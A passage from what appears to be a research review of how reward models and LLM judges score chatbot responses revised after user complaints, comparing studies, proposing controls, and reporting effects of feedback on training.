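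|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ Σ p(z | x) |Δ_z − Δ̂_z| + Σ |Δ̂_z| |p(z | x) − p̂(z | x)|.

The first sum is the error in comparing the responses once the purpose is known. The second is the error in guessing the purpose, which has a larger effect when the margin between the responses varies more with the purpose. Suppose the labelled script's margin over the plain one is +2 for users with a presentation and −1 for the rest. If 40 percent have a presentation, the true average margin is +0.2. An evaluator that gets both margins right but estimates the share at 20 percent calculates an average of −0.4 and picks the wrong script.

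A feedback message that makes the purpose plain removes the second sum and leaves the first. (The formula assumes that the evaluator averages over purposes in this way. The Borda result shows that ordinary training does so only approximately.)

Pitis and colleagues built RPR, the dataset in which the better of two responses depends on the context, to measure how well evaluators use a stated purpose. Without the context, accuracy is close to 50 percent by design. Two ordinary reward models, UltraRM and Mistral RM, reached 87.6 and 86.7 percent when given a one-sentence criterion, and 77.3 and 74.9 percent when given a scenario that only implied the criterion. After further training on such data, Mistral RM reached 98.5 percent with criteria and 96.2 percent with scenarios. Explicit complaints such as "Label the y-axis" are more like criteria, and hints such as "I'm presenting this on Monday"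 are more like scenarios, so complaints may move margins more than hints do, though nobody has shown this for feedback messages.

Reward models can also ignore an added criterion. On a set of Chatbot Arena comparisons, UltraRM agreed with the voters 77.1 percent of the time. Pitis and colleagues then added an instruction that the response should be a bad example and that poor responses should get higher ratings. Agreement should have fallen well below 50 percent, but it fell only to 71.9 percent. On another dataset, Preference Bench, the same instruction cut UltraRM's accuracy from 88.8 to 46.7 percent. Real user messages are very unlike these instructions, so the failure may not carry over to ordinary complaints. Still, the same text in the scoring prompt can have a large effect on one set of pairs and a small effect on another.

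The control for a change of task compares two responses whose writers both had only the request. Liu and colleagues' comparison of from-scratch and original responses comes close to this, and adding the feedback message moved its win rate by at most 5 points. But the win rate can stay nearly the same while many individual winners change, because the changes can cancel out. If two writers each label the axes half the time, a complaint about missing labels helps whichever script has them, so it can help each writer about equally often. The control therefore needs a count of changed winners as well as the win rates with and without the feedback.

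### One writer had the message in advance

A writer that has read the complaint can label the axis every time, so the changed verdicts mostly favour that writer and its win rate rises. This explanation fits Liu and colleagues' results, where the large shifts all favoured the one writer that had the message.

A change of context can change the winner only if a reward model's score depends strongly on how well a response fits its prompt. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested this dependence by pairing responses from HelpSteer2 with random prompts from the same dataset, related tasks written by a language model, and paraphrases of the original prompt. Some of the related tasks were superset questions, which are broader than the original. The table shows the average fall in score, or for paraphrases the average shift in either direction, in standard deviations of each model's ordinary scores.

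| Reward model | Random prompt | Related task | Superset question | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 3.16 | 2.16 | 1.00 | 0.18 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 3.60 | 2.55 | 1.19 | 0.23 |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RM | 1.09 | 1.08 | 0.67 | 0.14 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 3.65 | 1.90 | 0.82 | 0.17 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 3.25 | 2.16 | 0.77 | 0.20 |
| DPA-Mistral-7B | 3.37 | 1.77 | 0.76 | 0.12 |

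Of these, the superset question most resembles a feedback message, because the prompt now asks for something the response was not written to provide. Adding the complaint to the scoring prompt has the same effect on a from-scratch response. If only that response's score fell by about one standard deviation, many comparisons would reverse.

Prompt offsets make these figures harder to interpret, because each fall compares scores under two prompts. For random prompts the offsets should average out, because any prompt in the dataset can serve as the right one or a wrong one. When the researchers replaced each response with a stock reply that thanked the user and promised to help, the original prompt gave the highest of five scores 19 to 21 percent of the time, close to the 20 percent expected by chance. The offsets need not average out for superset questions. These models tend to give lower scores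 to responses to longer prompts, so part of the fall for superset questions may be an offset.

The same study also compared responses to a single prompt. On HelpSteer, with the right prompt, a response that people rated one standard deviation higher than the others scored 0.34 to 0.54 standard deviations higher. With random wrong prompts, this difference ranged from −0.22 to 0.26. It was negative for three of the six models, meaning that responses people rated higher tended to score lower. On HelpSteer2, wrong prompts weakened the relation, but it stayed positive for all six models.

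A likely reason for the reversal is that a good response is specific to its request, so its score drops more when the request changes. The same reason would explain why GPT-4o-mini's feedback-informed responses did so badly when the scoring prompt left out the feedback. Both explanations are conjecture.

Giving the message to both writers removes the advantage. When both had it in Liu and colleagues' study, the win rates moved by at most 1 point. A further control is needed for responses that match only the message's wording, for instance by opening with "You're right, the y-axis needs a label". Scoring the responses again with a reworded complaint would detect them. If the advantage depends on shared words, it should shrink, but the small paraphrase shifts in the table suggest that most of it would remain.

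### The response refers to something that isn't there

A chatbot that has read the first script may answer the complaint with "Add this line to the script above". That reply makes little sense if the reward model is given only the request. The complaint shows that an earlier chart existed, and the script is what the reply refers to, so adding each to the context should raise the reply's score relative to that of a complete new script.

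The evidence for this cause is indirect. *RAGferee* (Coman, Sorodoc and colleagues, 2025) trained reward models to judge answers that a chatbot had based on retrieved documents. Four models reached 70.0 to 75.2 percent accuracy on a benchmark where the right choice often depends on those documents. When the researchers trained the same models on the same kind of answer pairs without the documents, accuracy was 52.3 to 56.9 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The models had learned little about judging an answer against its source from the labels alone.

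General-purpose reward models can fail on such comparisons even when the prompt includes the documents. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 chose correctly 92.8 percent of the time when the documents contained the answer and the worse response was a refusal, but only 8.0 percent of the time when the documents didn't contain the answer and the better response was a refusal. A reward model like this would probably also favour a confident reply about the wrong script, so restoring the missing text doesn't guarantee that the evaluator will check the response against it.

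To isolate this cause, a researcher could edit each feedback-informed response so that it stands alone, replacing "the script above" with the script itself and leaving the solution unchanged. If the edited version does much better when judged with only the request as context, missing references were part of the problem. Because the edit makes responses longer, the researcher would also need to pad the from-scratch responses by a similar amount or compare only pairs of similar length.

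### The layout is unfamiliar

Dropping the original response leaves two user messages in a row, which may be rare or absent in the training data of a reward model trained on alternating turns. Placeholders for omitted turns are similarly unusual. An unfamiliar layout could change scores even if the meaning stayed the same.

Small details of the template can matter a great deal. Many templates close the response with an end-of-sequence token, and according to *Reward Auditor* (2025), a standard reward model computes its score from this token. Without it, the score comes from another token, which the linear layer was not trained to use.

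Modrzejewski and Radzikowski removed the end marker and repeated the test with random prompts. A wrong prompt had lowered URM's score by 3.25 standard deviations with the marker, but lowered it by only 0.28 without it, so URM hardly distinguished the right prompt from an unrelated one. The drop shrank from 3.64 to 0.68 for ArmoRM and from 3.16 to 0.51 for the Qwen-based Skywork model, but only from 3.60 to 2.22 for the Llama-based Skywork model. DPA's fixed layout has no end marker to remove. Removing the marker at the start of the text changed the figures by at most 0.12, so the effect depends on which part of the template is missing.

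A researcher who forgets the end marker could therefore find that context barely affects the win rate and wrongly conclude that it doesn't matter. The test provides less evidence about consecutive user messages, which leave the end marker in place. The best evidence for those is DPA's unusually large shift when the assistant's turns were missing, but that shift was in individual scores rather than win rates.

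With the longer prompt, several win rates in Liu and colleagues' tables moved away from 50 percent, including one that rose from 61 to 89 percent. If FsfairX had been choosing at random, every win rate would have moved towards 50 percent, so random choice can't be the main cause of the changes. An unfamiliar layout could still have favoured one kind of response.

Two controls would test for that. The researcher can put the same words into one user message instead of two, which changes only the layout. Or the researcher can replace the second message with something neutral, such as "Thanks, I'll try it", which keeps the layout and doesn't change the task. If the win rate changes with the neutral message, the complaint's content can't be the whole explanation.

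### The message asks for length or structure

Users often ask for information that the first response left out, and a writer that adds it will usually produce a longer response. Many reward models already favour longer responses and lists.

A length bonus that stays the same under both scoring prompts can't by itself change the winner, so the bonus would have to grow when the message is present. Some growth would be appropriate, since a user who asks for detail should get it. But any complaint might increase the bonus, even one about a wrong number. Malaviya and colleagues found the opposite change in people and LLM judges. When these evaluators had context, they cited surface properties such as style as reasons for their choices 5 to 7 percentage points less often.

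Scoring the same pair of responses after opposite requests would show whether a reward model follows the request or favours length. A researcher takes a long and a short response to one question and scores them once after "please give more detail" and once after "please keep it shorter". If the model follows the requests, the long response's advantage should grow after the first and shrink after the second. If it grows after both, the messages are strengthening a length bias.

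*RMGAP* (2026) applies a similar idea to style in general. For each of four responses in different styles, a language model writes a realistic prompt that favours that response. The instructions forbid explicit style labels such as "formal" or "concise", so a reward model has to infer the style the user would want.

### Crossing two responses with five scoring prompts

One experiment can apply several of these controls at once. Malaviya and colleagues partly did this by varying separately whether the writers and the evaluators had the context. They tested three of the four combinations, leaving out the one where the writers have the context and the evaluator doesn't. In Liu and colleagues' study, the feedback-informed responses did worst in that combination.

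For each request, the reward model scores the same two responses under five scoring prompts. S is the from-scratch response, and F is the feedback-informed response. The table gives invented win rates for 1,000 requests.

| Scoring prompt | In the plotting example | Win rate of F over S |
|---|---|---|
| Request only | The request for a sales chart | 20% |
| Real feedback | The request, then "The y-axis has no label" | 48% |
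| Another user's feedback | The request, then "The second verse doesn't rhyme" | 24% |
| Merged feedback | One message that contains the request and the real feedback | 46% |
| Full history | The request, the original script, then the real feedback | 58% |

Real feedback raises F's win rate by 28 points and an unrelated complaint raises it by 4, so about 24 points depend on the content of the message. If the unrelated complaint had also raised it by 28, the presence of a second message would be enough to explain the shift, and the result would not show how well F handled the real feedback. If the unrelated complaint had lowered F's win rate, the difference between the first two rows would understate the effect of the real feedback.

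Merging the two messages lowers F's win rate by only 2 points here, which suggests that the layout matters little. If it had fallen back to about 20 percent, that would have meant F's gain depended on two separate user turns. A researcher should then be cautious about trusting either figure, because both layouts contain the same words.

The full history adds another 10 points to F's win rate. This could mean that F refers to the original script, or that the reward model can now detect that S repeats the original's mistake. The stand-alone edit of F distinguishes the two, because the extra gain should mostly disappear for the edited version if the first explanation is right. If the full history had lowered F's win rate, the cause could have been that F kept faults from the original that a fresh start avoided, or that the complaint had less influence on the reward model in a longer text.

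When choosing unrelated messages, the researcher should screen out those like "Make it shorter", which fit almost any request, and test them separately. The researcher should also pair each request with several unrelated messages. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used four wrong prompts per response and found that scores varied about as much with the choice of wrong prompt as with the choice of response. When they used wrong prompts about as long as the right one, the average falls in score changed very little.

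The real messages need checking too. *WildReward* (2026) reports that of 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat, about 17 percent contained negative feedback, 1 percent positive feedback and 82 percent neither. At that rate, finding 1,000 real complaints would take about 6,000 follow-ups, even with a perfect classifier. Some of the complaints were unjustified, as when a user objected to a proper refusal. If a reward model then shifts its scores towards the response the user wanted, the complaint has had an effect, but that response may be no better.

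All five prompts should use the same 1,000 pairs. If each prompt had its own sample, a difference in win rate could come from the mix of requests or from how much F and S differed in that sample. Using the same pairs also lets the researcher count how many change winner. Suppose that between the request alone and the real feedback, 330 pairs switch from S to F and 50 from F to S, which gives the rise of 28 points. With the unrelated feedback, 90 switch to F and 50 to S. The win rate then rises by only 4 points, even though an irrelevant sentence changed the winner in 14 percent of pairs.

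The comparison between real and unrelated feedback also becomes more precise. If F wins 300 pairs only with the real message and 60 only with the unrelated one, the difference is 24 points, with a 95 percent interval of about ±3.4 points. The researcher should also report the average change in F's margin.

Comparing only F and S cannot separate a change of task from the advance knowledge of F's writer. The researcher therefore adds a second from-scratch response, S₂, and scores it against S under the same five prompts. Neither writer has read the complaint, so the win rate should stay near 50 percent under all five. To measure how often the complaint changes the choice between two uninformed responses, the researcher counts the pairs whose winner changes with real feedback and subtracts the number that change with unrelated feedback. If the difference is large, the complaint changes the task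 even when neither response was written to address it. If the difference is close to zero while F still gains 24 points over S, F's gain depends on something its writer had read.

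## Whether the preferred response is the better one

A user asks a chatbot for a pasta recipe, gets one with bacon and cream, and replies that it should be vegan. A vegan recipe is now the better response for this user, but it may not be for anyone else who sends the same request, since most people who want a pasta recipe are happy with cheese. Don-Yehiya and colleagues use a vegan pasta recipe as their example of feedback that could help a chatbot adapt to one person but shouldn't change how it answers everybody.

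Suppose 10 percent of the people who ask for a pasta recipe are vegans, and a vegan recipe is 5 points more useful to them than one with bacon but 1 point less useful to everyone else. The vegan recipe's average advantage across all these people is 0.1 × 5 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.4 points, but its advantage for the user who has just asked for a vegan recipe is 5 points.

The two scoring prompts that Liu and colleagues used roughly match these two meanings of "better". Given only the request, a perfect evaluator would choose the response that suits people who send that request in general, because the request doesn't mention this user's diet. Given the feedback message as well, it would choose the response that suits this user. The winner can therefore change between the two prompts without either choice being wrong.

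Some user complaints should not change which response wins. If a recipe says to boil spaghetti for 40 minutes and the user points out the mistake, the corrected recipe is better for everybody, so a perfect evaluator would choose it with or without the complaint. An evaluator that chooses it only after reading the complaint failed to catch the mistake on its own.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues estimated how common each kind of complaint is. They used one language model to extract negative feedback from real conversations and another, Gemini 3 Flash, to classify whether each message would improve the response for other people asking the same question. Gemini classified 47.9 percent of the messages as useful to others in this way. A human annotator reviewed 165 of the classifications, found 86.1 percent correct and 7.3 percent incorrect, and lacked the expertise to judge the rest. So about half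 of the complaints concern one user's taste or circumstances, and for those the better response can depend on whose benefit the evaluator is supposed to measure.

### Repairing a response with and without feedback

In Liu and colleagues' study, responses written with the user's complaint failed to beat responses written from scratch, even when the reward model had read the complaint too. Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that feedback does improve responses and that automatic evaluators fail to notice. To test this they needed responses with a known fault, so they planted errors of four kinds in good ones:

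| Planted error | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect swapped | High inflation made the central bank raise interest rates | The rise in interest rates caused the high inflation |
| Crucial detail omitted | A database command that deletes inactive accounts | The same command without the condition, which deletes every account |
| Name or thing replaced | Import pandas to handle the table | Import numpy to handle the table |
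| Logic reversed | Install only if the user is an administrator | Install only if the user is not an administrator |

The good responses are answers by OpenAI's o3 to 500 difficult questions, mostly about programming, mathematics and logic. Gemini 3 Flash inserted each kind of error into each response, producing 2,000 flawed versions. Annotators checked 64 of these and found 92.2 percent clearly wrong. In a separate set of creative writing tasks, only 59.4 percent of 32 altered responses were wrong, so the main results exclude creative writing.

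Gemini 3 Flash also wrote three short user messages about each error. The first gave the correction ("You put < instead of >"), the second gave the location of the problem ("Check your if statement"), and the third was only an objection ("Nope"). For comparison, the researchers took 1,000 real feedback messages from ShareLM that had passed the filter for usefulness to everybody.

A large model, Gemini 3 Flash, and a small one, Qwen3-8B, then revised the flawed responses. Each wrote a feedback-informed response after reading the conversation, the flawed response and the user's complaint, and an unaided revision after reading the same material without the complaint. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged whether each revision had fixed the problem. For this task it read the feedback, and for planted errors it always received the message with the correction.

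| Flawed responses | Reviser | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | Large | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Planted errors | Small | 49.2% | 80.8% |
| Real complaints | Large | 70% | 89% |
| Real complaints | Small | 26% | 53% |

The paper has two sets of results for the small reviser on planted errors. The text has 42.7 percent without feedback and 77.9 percent with it, while the tables have 49.2 and 80.8 percent. This report uses the figures from the tables because they equal the averages of the results for the four kinds of error. The gain from feedback is more than 30 points in both sets.

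A third figure doesn't fit either version. The researchers count 574 planted errors that the small reviser fixed only when it had feedback. If feedback raised the rate by 31.6 points over 2,000 responses, that count must be at least 632. A count of 574 would be possible with about 1,800 responses or fewer, so some revisions may be missing.

Vague complaints also helped. With feedback that indicated only that the response was wrong, the small reviser fixed 59.5 percent of the planted errors and the large one 89.7 percent. The improvement over revising without feedback was about a third of the improvement from the full correction. Without feedback, the reviser had no indication that the response contained an error, so feedback helps partly by indicating that there is one.

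### What the judge preferred

The researchers next asked Gemini 3.1 Pro to choose between the two revisions of each response. This time they gave it the conversation up to the user's request, followed by the two revisions in random order. They left out the feedback message, which a reward model also lacks when its scoring prompt contains only the request.

Over all cases, the judge chose the unaided revision more often than the feedback-informed response in three of the four comparisons. With the large reviser and planted errors, for example, it chose the unaided revision 37.8 percent of the time and the feedback-informed response 27.2 percent, and called the rest ties. These choices could be correct, because the large reviser usually fixed the error with or without feedback, and an unaided revision that also improved other parts of the response may be better overall.

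The stricter test uses only the cases in which the feedback-informed response fixed the problem and the unaided revision did not:

| Flawed responses | Reviser | Cases | Judge chose feedback-informed | Judge chose unaided | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | Large | 205 | 54.6% | 39.0% | 6.3% |
| Planted errors | Small | 574 | 80.8% | 17.3% | 1.9% |
| Real complaints | Large | 215 | 34.0% | 62.8% | 3.3% |
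| Real complaints | Small | 274 | 54.0% | 40.5% | 5.5% |

Don-Yehiya and colleagues count a tie as a failure, which is fair if one response is right and the other wrong. Excluding ties makes little difference, as the judge then chose the feedback-informed response 58, 82, 35 and 57 percent of the time.

The judge can recognise the planted errors in easier conditions. When it compared o3's responses with the flawed copies, which differed only in the error, it preferred the originals at least 96.6 percent of the time for every kind of error. Two revisions of the same response differ in many other ways, which makes a single wrong operator easier to overlook. The remaining errors are also hard to find, since the reviser had already missed them when working without help.

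The researchers have some evidence that a model is more likely to miss an error when judging if it can't find that error when revising. Gemini 3 Flash judged pairs of revisions by Qwen3-8B in which only the feedback-informed response was right. It chose correctly in 87.7 percent of cases where it had fixed the same error without help as a reviser, and in 72.2 percent of cases where it had needed feedback. This pattern would explain why Gemini 3.1 Pro did much better on Qwen3-8B's revisions than on those of Gemini 3 Flash, a model closer to its own ability.

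Polish seems to matter as well. The researchers took unaided revisions by Gemini 3 Flash that still contained the error and had the model produce two further revisions of each, one with the feedback and one without. The judge preferred the version without feedback 57.3 percent of the time and the version with feedback 28.9 percent. In the 123 cases where only the version with feedback had fixed the error, the judge chose it 34.2 percent of the time. Both versions had been revised twice, so the number of revisions can't explain the preference. The researchers attribute it to style, which fits a model's classification of the changes: feedback led to more corrections of content, and unaided revision led to more changes of tone and formatting.

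The judge showed hardly any bias against feedback in a smaller trial with a third reviser, GPT-OSS-20B. On about 400 planted errors, feedback raised the share fixed from 48.5 to 54.7 percent. Where only the feedback-informed response was right, the judge chose it 95.2 percent of the time. The paper presents this trial as consistent with the others, but it matches them only in showing that feedback helps. The 95.2 percent figure probably comes from only a few dozen cases, and the gap in ability between judge and reviser may again be why the judge's choices were so different.

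### How good the evidence against the judge is

The stricter test depends on knowing which revisions fixed the problem, and an LLM judge decided that too. Its decisions are reliable for planted errors, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 against human annotators on 94 samples. On 63 samples with real complaints, kappa was only 0.24, not much better than chance. A message such as "that's wrong" doesn't specify what a correct revision would contain, so neither people nor models can be sure that a revision has fixed the problem.

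Labelling mistakes like these make the pairwise judge look worse than it is. Suppose a fifth of the 205 planted-error cases were mislabelled, and the judge chose the feedback-informed response in 27.2 percent of those, the same as its overall rate. Its rate on the correctly labelled cases would then be (54.6 − 0.2 × 27.2) / 0.8, or about 61 percent, compared with 54.6 percent across all 205.

The problem is more serious for the real complaints. With the large reviser, the judge chose the feedback-informed response in 32.5 percent of all cases and in 34.0 percent of the cases labelled as fixed only by that response. Either the judge couldn't recognise a fix at all, or many of the cases were mislabelled. With a kappa of 0.24, we can't tell which from the 34 percent figure. For planted errors, the rate doubled from 27.2 percent of all cases to 54.6 percent of the cases labelled this way, so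 those labels clearly reflected a difference that the judge could partly detect.

The researchers did not have people check the judge's choices between revisions. They tried this on a small scale and found it too hard, because the responses were long and the subjects too varied. Their annotators also couldn't guarantee that a revision had introduced no new faults. When the error is a command that deletes every account, we can safely assume that the response without it is better overall. With real complaints, a revision might address the complaint and still be worse in some other respect.

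The argument depends on the filter for real complaints, because only complaints that apply to everybody can show that the judge chose wrongly. A judge that has not read "make it vegan" makes no mistake when it prefers the recipe with bacon. The results therefore provide little evidence about the other half of the complaints, which contain information no evaluator could have guessed from the request.

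The obvious remedy is to give the judge the user's feedback. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024) did something similar in *WildFeedback*. GPT-4 read WildChat conversations that contained complaints and summarised what each user wanted. Models then wrote new responses with this summary in their instructions. GPT-4 compared 500 of these with responses written without the summary, first unaided and then with the user's preferences as a checklist. Without the checklist, it often chose the response written without the summary. With it, GPT-4 chose the response written with the summary more often, over 70 percent of the time when GPT-4 had written that response but only about half the time when a smaller model had.

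Since the writer and the judge worked from the same summary, the result mainly shows that GPT-4 could follow its instructions and recognise that it had. Unless the summary was right, the result doesn't show that the user would be happier. The checklist is also not straightforward to apply. GPT-4's choices matched a human annotator's 57 percent of the time, and two human annotators matched each other 63 percent of the time.

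Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested LLM judges, not reward models. Reward models have similar biases toward length and structure, and they score each response separately, which might make a small error even easier to miss. The finding therefore plausibly carries over to them. Testing a reward model on responses with planted errors would be easy and would settle the question.

### Two baselines for the same question

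Don-Yehiya and colleagues conclude that a problem in the evaluation led Liu and colleagues to find feedback unhelpful. This could explain why the feedback-informed response lost so heavily to the from-scratch response when the scoring prompt contained only the request. It explains less well why the feedback-informed response still failed to win when the prompt also included the feedback message, because the reward model then had the information that the LLM judge lacked.

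A difference in design may account for more of the disagreement. The two studies gave their writers different things to read:

| | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Request only | From-scratch response (Liu and colleagues) | Neither study |
| Request and original response | Unaided revision (Don-Yehiya and colleagues) | Feedback-informed response (both studies) |

Write q(R), q(R, O) and q(R, O, F) for the average quality of responses by a writer that has read the request, the request and the original response, or both of these and the feedback. Then

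q(R, O, F) − q(R) = [q(R, O, F) − q(R, O)] + [q(R, O) − q(R)].

Liu and colleagues measured the left side, while Don-Yehiya and colleagues measured only the first bracket, the effect of the feedback alone. The second bracket is the effect of reading the original response, which could well be negative because models tend to repeat faults from earlier replies. If feedback adds 1.5 points and a poor first draft subtracts 1.6, the feedback helps, but the feedback-informed response still scores 0.1 points lower than one written from scratch.

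The quality of the first draft probably matters a great deal. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini revise responses from weaker chatbots, and starting again is a sensible way to deal with a weak draft. The planted errors were single faults in responses by o3, a stronger model than the small reviser, Qwen3-8B, which would have done badly to start again. Feedback should help more when it identifies the only fault in a good draft than when the draft has many faults.

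The two studies also used different complaints. Many of the "complaints" in the earlier study may have been ordinary follow-ups. The later study used either messages written for a known error or messages that had passed the filter. Testing all four kinds of writer in one experiment, with the same requests and evaluator, would show how much each difference contributes.

### What happened when models learned from the responses

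Liu and colleagues also compared the two kinds of response by training other models on them and testing those models on new questions. If feedback-informed responses are better, a model trained to imitate them should improve more.

They trained two older open models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on GPT-4o-mini's responses to 20,000 conversations at a time. They tested the results on MT-Bench, which has 80 hand-written questions of two turns each, and on 500 questions from WildBench, which come from real users and are about five times as long. GPT-4 graded the answers. The scores below are averages over five training runs, for models trained on responses to requests that had drawn complaints:

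| Training conversations | Model | MT-Bench, from scratch | MT-Bench, feedback-informed | WildBench, from scratch | WildBench, feedback-informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS | Vicuna-7B | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.65 | 24.47 |
| LMSYS | Mistral-7B | 5.87 | 5.86 | 48.97 | 41.47 |
| WildChat | Vicuna-7B | 6.38 | 6.86 | 27.97 | 23.38 |
| WildChat | Mistral-7B | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.66 | 31.80 |

On MT-Bench, training on the feedback-informed responses gave better results in three of four comparisons and made no difference in the fourth. On WildBench, it gave worse results in all four. Vicuna-7B scored 26.0 on WildBench before this training, and learning from feedback-informed responses lowered its score.

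The win rates predicted the WildBench results fairly well. The feedback-informed response had done worse against the from-scratch response on WildChat than on LMSYS, and the losses on WildBench were also larger with WildChat data, slightly for Vicuna-7B and much larger for Mistral-7B. On MT-Bench, the win rates predicted the opposite of what happened. The feedback-informed responses helped there, most of all with the WildChat data, where their win rates had been lowest.

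Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference between the benchmarks. Training on cases where a chatbot had failed may help with MT-Bench's easier questions but not with harder ones. Alternatively, WildBench's requests may already be so specific that a model trained to guess at unspoken wishes follows them less closely. The vegan recipe suggests how the second could happen. The training teaches the model to answer the original request with the response informed by feedback, before the user has given any. A model trained on enough such examples would learn to answer "give me a pasta recipe" with a vegan one.

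The statistics are less decisive than the paper suggests. Its significance tests compare each of the two methods in the table with a third, training on from-scratch responses to random requests, rather than with each other. The paper describes all the MT-Bench differences as significant and takes this as confirmation that feedback helps, but Mistral-7B scored lower after training on feedback-informed LMSYS responses (5.86) than after training on responses to random requests (6.02). Most of the differences in the table are well outside the variation between training runs, but that variation doesn't include the effect of which 80 questions happen to be in MT-Bench.

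Changing the grading instructions had little effect on the ranking. When the researchers used WildBench's own instructions to grade the Vicuna models trained on WildChat, all the scores were much lower, but the model trained on feedback-informed responses still came last. GPT-4 did the grading in each case, so the benchmark scores are a second check on the responses but still come from an automatic evaluator. GPT-4 could miss small corrections, as Don-Yehiya and colleagues found Gemini did.

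### Other attempts to learn from complaints

Jin and colleagues ran a similar comparison with better results for feedback. They used preference optimisation to train one copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on rewrites guided by the user's complaint and another on responses written from scratch.

The guided rewrites helped most when responses were judged by an individual user's preferences. In that test, OpenAI's o3 read a summary of a WildChat user's preferences, taken from earlier conversations, and chose between the trained model's response and ChatGPT's original one. The model trained on guided rewrites won 52.0 percent of the time, and the one trained on from-scratch responses won 46.3 percent. The difference was much smaller on two benchmarks that don't involve a particular user. On AlpacaEval, adjusted for length, the guided-rewrite model scored 35.2 and the from-scratch model 34.7, and on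 Arena-Hard they scored 51.2 and 50.0. One would expect roughly this pattern if much of the feedback reflected what particular users like.

Ten people also compared responses, and they preferred the model trained on guided rewrites to the untrained Llama 72.6 percent of the time. This confirms that the training worked, but it doesn't show that the complaints were the reason, because the ten people didn't compare the two trained models with each other.

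Two features of the method may explain why feedback did better here than in Liu and colleagues' training experiments. The researchers instructed the model not to mention the feedback or make the response much longer, so that the rewrites could stand alone. They also used a reward model to help discard poor rewrites. Without this filtering, training on guided rewrites gained only 2.5 points in the test with user preferences and 3.3 on the general benchmarks, compared with around 20 points when the rewrites were filtered. Much of the benefit therefore depended on a reward model, the kind of evaluator whose judgment is in question.

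In mathematics, an evaluator's taste matters less because answers are right or wrong. Jin and colleagues simulated users who pointed out the first faulty step in a solution without correcting it, then trained Llama on the resulting rewrites. The model's average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks rose from 26.5 to 31.8 percent. The experiment had no from-scratch version, so some of the gain may come from extra training on mathematics.

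Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, avoid rewrites and reward models altogether. Their method asks how likely the model would have been to write each token of the original response if it had known what the user would say next. The learning signal for the token yᵢ is

Aᵢ = log [π(yᵢ | x, o, y₍<ᵢ₎) / π(yᵢ | x, y₍<ᵢ₎)],

where π is the probability that the model assigns, x is the conversation up to the request, o is the user's next message, and y₍<ᵢ₎ is the part of the response before that token. Training makes a token more likely if Aᵢ is positive and less likely if it is negative. If a user asks for a yes or no, gets a full sentence, and objects, the words after "yes" become less likely. The model that supplies the upper probability has the request and the feedback as guidance but doesn't get the finished original response as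 a draft to revise. Neither of the two studies above tested a writer in that position.

Training on 14,000 WildChat conversations selected for containing feedback improved Qwen3-8B on all five reported tests. Its win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 49.3 to 51.9 percent, and accuracy at following precise instructions rose from 83.9 to 85.0 percent. With 14,000 conversations chosen at random, the gains on these two tests were about half as large, and the score on Arena-Hard's difficult questions fell from 14.0 to 13.4. Real feedback therefore seems to contain something useful for people in general, though the improvements are small and the only comparison is with the model before training.

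The effects were much larger when the model was trained to please one user. Kleine Buening and colleagues had a language model play a user who liked short, casual, beginner-friendly summaries, and trained Qwen3-4B on that user's reactions. A judge that knew these preferences chose the trained model's summaries over the untrained model's more than 85 percent of the time after 50 interactions, and more than 95 percent after 200. In another run, the simulated user's preferences were reversed after 250 interactions, and the model reversed what it had learned, so its new summaries would have been worse by the user's original preferences.

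*WildReward* uses feedback to train the reward model instead of the chatbot. The training data was 186,000 responses from WildChat. A language model labelled each response with one of four levels of satisfaction, based on the user's next message. The researchers then used the reward model to pick training pairs for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. When the chatbot generated new responses throughout training, its average over six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6, compared with 60.4 when ArmoRM, a conventional reward model, picked the pairs. With pairs collected in advance, the average rose only to 58.6. Users' reactions can therefore be used to train a reward model that is useful for new requests, but the improvement also depends on how the chatbot is trained with it.

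The same study found that a small number of user complaints could make a reward model much less likely to favor proper refusals. Some users had objected when a chatbot properly refused a dangerous request. They had said clearly what they wanted, but the refusal was still the better response, so the researchers corrected the labels on 572 such responses. Without the corrections, the smaller of their two reward models scored the proper refusal higher in only 28.5 percent of test pairs, compared with 90.4 percent with them. Its accuracy on harmless requests, where the helpful answer should score higher, rose from 72.0 to 97.0 percent without the corrections, because it had learned to give refusals of any kind lower scores.
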